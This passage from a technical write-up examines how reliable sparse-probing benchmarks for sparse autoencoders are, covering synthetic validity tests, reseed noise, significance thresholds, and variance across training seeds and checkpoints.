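The validity test depends on a single family of synthetic models. Their settings are partly guesses, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go. Some real features may not be single directions. *SynthSAEBench* lists these limits and recommends using synthetic data alongside tests on language models.

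Chanin repeated the test on the three altered models, with five trained SAEs each. For single common features at k = 16, the correlations between probing and GT-MCC were 0.90, 1.00 and 0.00. The zero came from the model with less active features, where GT-MCC did not rise or fall steadily with L0. Five SAEs are too few to tell whether probing really fails on that model.

The ranking of architectures also changes from one synthetic dataset to another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both GT-MCC and GT-F1, while Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions further improved Matching Pursuit's reconstruction but worsened its recovery, apparently because it used the accidental overlap between directions. But on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, Matryoshka did about as badly as JumpReLU and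 BatchTopK, and TopK recovered far more features than any of them.

Those data had 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, so the feature directions overlapped far more. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which differs only in applying the limit across a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The validity test included BatchTopK but not TopK, so it doesn't show whether probing would detect a difference this large.

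Synthetic tests also leave out several difficulties of real probing. Every label is correct and corresponds exactly to a feature or a simple combination of features. Each example is a single activation, so the tests don't measure the effect of averaging latents over a text. The labels have no accidental cues, such as text length or a final full stop. On real datasets, such cues allowed some latents to score highly without detecting the labelled concept.

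## Repeatability and power to tell dictionaries apart

Published probing scores for different dictionaries often differ by only a few percentage points. A gap that small may mean one dictionary is better, but it can also come from random choices in the test or in the SAE's training. Chanin measured how both sources of randomness affect scores on SAEBench sparse probing and sae-probes.

### Reseed noise

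Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times, each with a different random seed, to isolate the randomness of the test. He did this mainly on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, then repeated the experiment on the three other SAEs from the earlier comparison of language models, so the results cover three model families. The table gives the standard deviation of the average accuracy over the five runs, in percentage points.

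| Language model and SAE width | SAEBench sparse probing, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At k = 1, sae-probes is clearly the steadier of the two tests on the two Gemma SAEs and the GPT-2 SAE, but the tests are about equally noisy on the Llama SAE.

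Karvonen and colleagues require every metric in their suite to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the seed achieves this by repeating the same random choices each time, but this doesn't measure how much the score would change under other choices.

Chanin turned off the reuse of stored activations so that the runs would be independent, which suggests that a new seed draws new texts. If so, some noise is unavoidable. On one task with 1,000 test texts and 75% accuracy, the random choice of test texts gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which averaging over 35 independent tasks reduces to about 0.2. The remaining noise may come from the training texts, since a new sample can change which latent has the largest mean difference. This replaces the probe's only input at k = 1 but may replace just one of five at k = 5. That would explain why the noise on the wider Gemma SAE falls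 from 0.9 to 0.3 points as k rises, but the noise on the Llama SAE does not fall.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Chanin calculates that the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The threefold difference in standard deviation between the wider Gemma SAE and the Llama SAE at k = 1 could therefore be partly due to chance.

### The smallest reliable difference

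Suppose a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap between their scores could be noise from reseeding. If the runs are independent and each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is known, the gap must exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\,\sigma$, to be significant at the 5% level.

But $\sigma$ is not known, and Chanin has only the estimate $s$ from five runs. The appropriate multiplier then comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has wider tails to allow for the uncertainty in $s$. It is 2.776 instead of 1.96, so the threshold is

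$$|\Delta|^{*}=2.776\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

On the wider Gemma SAE, this gives 0.035 (3.5 percentage points) at k = 1 and 0.012 (1.2 percentage points) at k = 5 for SAEBench sparse probing. For sae-probes, it gives 0.004 at k = 1 and 0.008 at k = 5.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For $S$ runs of each, Chanin gives the formula

$$|\Delta|^{*}_{S}=t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\;s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

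where $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}$ is the multiplier from the t-distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This works out at about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. The paper states $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which are the values the formula would give without the factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The thresholds below use the formula as written, again in percentage points for the wider Gemma SAE.

| Test | One run of each SAE | Three runs of each | Five runs of each |
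|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench sparse probing, k = 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, k = 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At k = 1, a one-point gap between SAEs on SAEBench sparse probing would need eight runs of each SAE to count as reliable, while on sae-probes one run of each would be enough.

On SAEBench sparse probing at k = 1, for example, the narrower of the two Gemma SAEs scores 3.4 points higher than the wider one. Both scores are averages over five runs, for which the threshold is 1.3 points, so the gap is clearly larger than reseed noise can explain. With only one run of each, the same gap would fall just short of the 3.5-point threshold.

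Someone who ran each SAE only once would usually see a gap of between about 1.5 and 5.3 points, rather than exactly 3.4, because both scores are noisy. The gap would pass the threshold a little less than half the time. The threshold also depends on which SAE supplies $s$. With the narrower SAE's standard deviation of 0.4 points, the threshold for single runs would be only 1.6 points. Chanin therefore recommends treating the published thresholds as a rule of thumb and recalculating them for the SAE in question when more precision matters.

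At k = 5, the gap between the same two SAEs is 1.9 points, which is large enough to be reliable from one run of each. On sae-probes, their gap at k = 5 is 0.6 points, which is below the 0.8 needed for a reliable comparison with one run but above the 0.3 needed with five.

The calculation assumes that the two SAEs' runs are independent. If both runs use the same seed, they probably test the SAEs on the same texts, so some of the noise cancels out of the difference and the threshold may be too strict. The noise from selecting latents would not cancel in the same way, because each SAE has its own latents.

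A more serious limit is that the threshold covers only the noise of the test. A gap above it shows that two particular SAEs differ, but not that one design is better than the other, because retraining an SAE with the same settings can also change its score. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the scores of five SAEs that differed only in their training seed had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on sae-probes at k = 1, about four times the reseed noise on either Gemma Scope SAE.

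### Scores across training checkpoints

A test that gave every SAE the same score would have no noise, but it could not tell SAEs apart. Chanin therefore compared the noise with the size of the differences between SAEs.

For the first comparison, Chanin used the four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens, all on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and deliberately different from one another. Two used the BatchTopK design and two the Matryoshka design, and within each pair one had 50 active latents per token and the other 100. Chanin saved each SAE 28 times, starting before training, and ran the tests on every snapshot.

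The signal-to-noise ratio compares two standard deviations:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\text{spread of the four SAEs' average scores}}{\text{jitter of each SAE's scores around its own trend}}$$

The averages leave out the first 100 million tokens of training. The trend is a smooth curve fitted to each SAE's scores, so steady improvement during training does not count as noise. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ by about as much as a single SAE's score jumps between snapshots. Chanin considers a ratio of 2 or more comfortable.

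For sae-probes the ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6, depending on k. For SAEBench sparse probing it was 4.2 at k = 1 and fell to 2.8 at k = 10. Both tests can therefore tell these four SAEs apart, though their ratios are well below the 14.2 for squared reconstruction error.

SAEBench sparse probing separates the SAEs best at k = 1, even though its reseed noise was often highest there. This is probably because the differences between SAEs shrink as k rises. With a larger k, several latents together can make up for a weaker dictionary's lack of one good latent for the concept.

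The high ratio for reconstruction error is not a reason to prefer it, because this set of SAEs made the comparison easy. An SAE with 100 active latents can almost always reconstruct activations better than a similar one with 50. A score with a high ratio separates the SAEs consistently but can still rank them wrongly. The main evidence that probing ranks SAEs by quality is that its ranking correlates with recovery of the true features on synthetic data.

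The experiment also used only one training seed per SAE, because each took about 12 hours to train on a data-centre graphics card. A difference between two of the four SAEs could come from the design, the number of active latents or random variation between training runs.

### Four similar dictionaries

SAE developers usually compare versions that differ much less than this. Chanin's second experiment used four variants of the Matryoshka design, all with 100 active latents per token. The training code drew the sizes of the nested inner parts at random at every step, and the variants differed only in how many sizes it drew, from one to four.

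Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, for 300 million tokens, and scored nine snapshots from each of the 12 runs. This gives 108 scores for each test and value of k. Chanin divided the variance of the scores into differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes between snapshots of the same run. The last column shows how many different variants came first across the three seeds.

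| Score | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between snapshots | Different winners in three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 2 | 15% | 34% | 50% | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 10 | 14% | 18% | 68% | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 16 | 17% | 21% | 62% | 3 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% | 3 |
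| SAEBench sparse probing, k = 2 | 8% | 57% | 35% | 2 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, k = 5 | 9% | 64% | 26% | 2 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, k = 10 | 15% | 45% | 40% | 2 |

On SAEBench sparse probing at k = 1, a different variant scored best under each of the three training seeds, so the winner would have depended on the seed if each variant had been trained only once. This disagreement alone shows little, since random scores would produce three different winners about 38% of the time. The variance in scores is stronger evidence, because only 5% of it lies between variants, while 71% lies between training seeds.

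Most of the variance comes from differences between training runs that persist from snapshot to snapshot, so reducing it requires training more SAEs rather than rerunning the test on the same ones. Some of these differences may be real. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of features recur when an SAE is retrained with another seed. Whether a dictionary has one good latent for surgeons may therefore depend on the training run, which would affect its score at k = 1.

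For sae-probes, differences between variants account for 27% of the variance at k = 1 and 25% at k = 5. Chanin simulated the same analysis with random noise and got a share above 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. That simulation is lenient because it treats all 108 scores as independent, even though nine snapshots of the same run are affected by the same random variation.

A stricter check compares the variance between variants with the variance between training seeds. If the four variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would still differ by chance, with about a third of the variance between seeds. The variance between these averages is more than three times the variance between seeds at k = 1, and almost three times at k = 5. These ratios correspond to p-values of around 0.01, so the signal at these two settings is probably real. At k = 2, however, the ratio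 is only 0.4, close to what chance would produce. There is no obvious reason why sae-probes should work at k = 1 and k = 5 but not at k = 2, and with three seeds per variant the individual percentages are imprecise.

Even when sae-probes gives consistent results, it's unclear whether they are correct. At k = 5, the variant with two sizes scored best under every seed, but the variant with one size had the lowest reconstruction error every time. Nobody knows which of the four variants is better, or whether they differ in how well their latents match concepts. If they don't differ in this way, a test that fails to separate them is working correctly, and it would be a mistake to name a winner.

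Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200 and comparing them with baselines across that range, partly to avoid mistaking noise for progress. This also makes the comparison less dependent on luck in training, since each L0 value adds another trained SAE. If two designs were equally good and the noise were independent, a given one would lead at all six L0 values 1.6% of the time.

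### Disagreement between values of k

If k-sparse probing measures a stable property of a dictionary, it should rank dictionaries in broadly similar order at different values of k. Chanin reports that SAEBench sparse probing rankings of the four Matryoshka variants at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, and describes this as an inconsistency within one metric family.

This result is very weak evidence, because it comes from ranking only four variants with one training seed. Two unrelated rankings of four items would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time (9 of the 24 possible orders). Chanin also picked the pair as a striking example from a large table of comparisons. Since the ranking at k = 1 changed with every training seed, the simplest explanation is that at least one of the two rankings was mostly noise.

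Some disagreement between values of k would be legitimate, because feature splitting lowers scores more at k = 1 than at k = 10. But showing that feature splitting changes the ranking would require more SAEs and several training seeds.

### Why sae-probes is steadier

Chanin attributes the advantage of sae-probes to its larger number of datasets and its cross-validated regularization, and suggests both as improvements for other SAE tests. Averaging over more datasets should help because it reduces the effect of luck on any one of them, such as when a training run happens to produce a poor latent for one concept. Cross-validation should help because it makes the score depend less on a single penalty setting that might suit some dictionaries better than others.

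If the tasks are independent and equally noisy, the noise in their average falls with the square root of their number, so going from 35 tasks to 113 should reduce it by a factor of about 1.8. On the wider Gemma SAE at k = 5, it fell by a factor of about 1.5, which the larger number of tasks could explain by itself. At k = 1, it fell by a factor of almost nine, far more than the larger number of tasks would account for.

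Regularization is unlikely to account for the rest, because the penalty has little effect at k = 1. Other differences between the tests may be the cause, such as the choice of tokens or the larger average test set in sae-probes. A new seed may also change less in sae-probes, for instance by redrawing fewer texts. In that case, its low reseed noise would make it look more precise than it is. But sae-probes also does better in the checkpoint and training-seed experiments, which don't rely on reseeding.

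No experiment has separated these effects, but anyone with results for several SAEs could isolate the first without running a language model again. According to *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the package saves a separate result file for every dataset, so they could repeatedly draw 35 of the 113 datasets at random and recalculate the noise and the signal-to-noise ratio. If the advantage disappeared, the number of datasets would be the main cause. Testing regularization would require running the original 35 tasks with and without cross-validation, changing nothing else.
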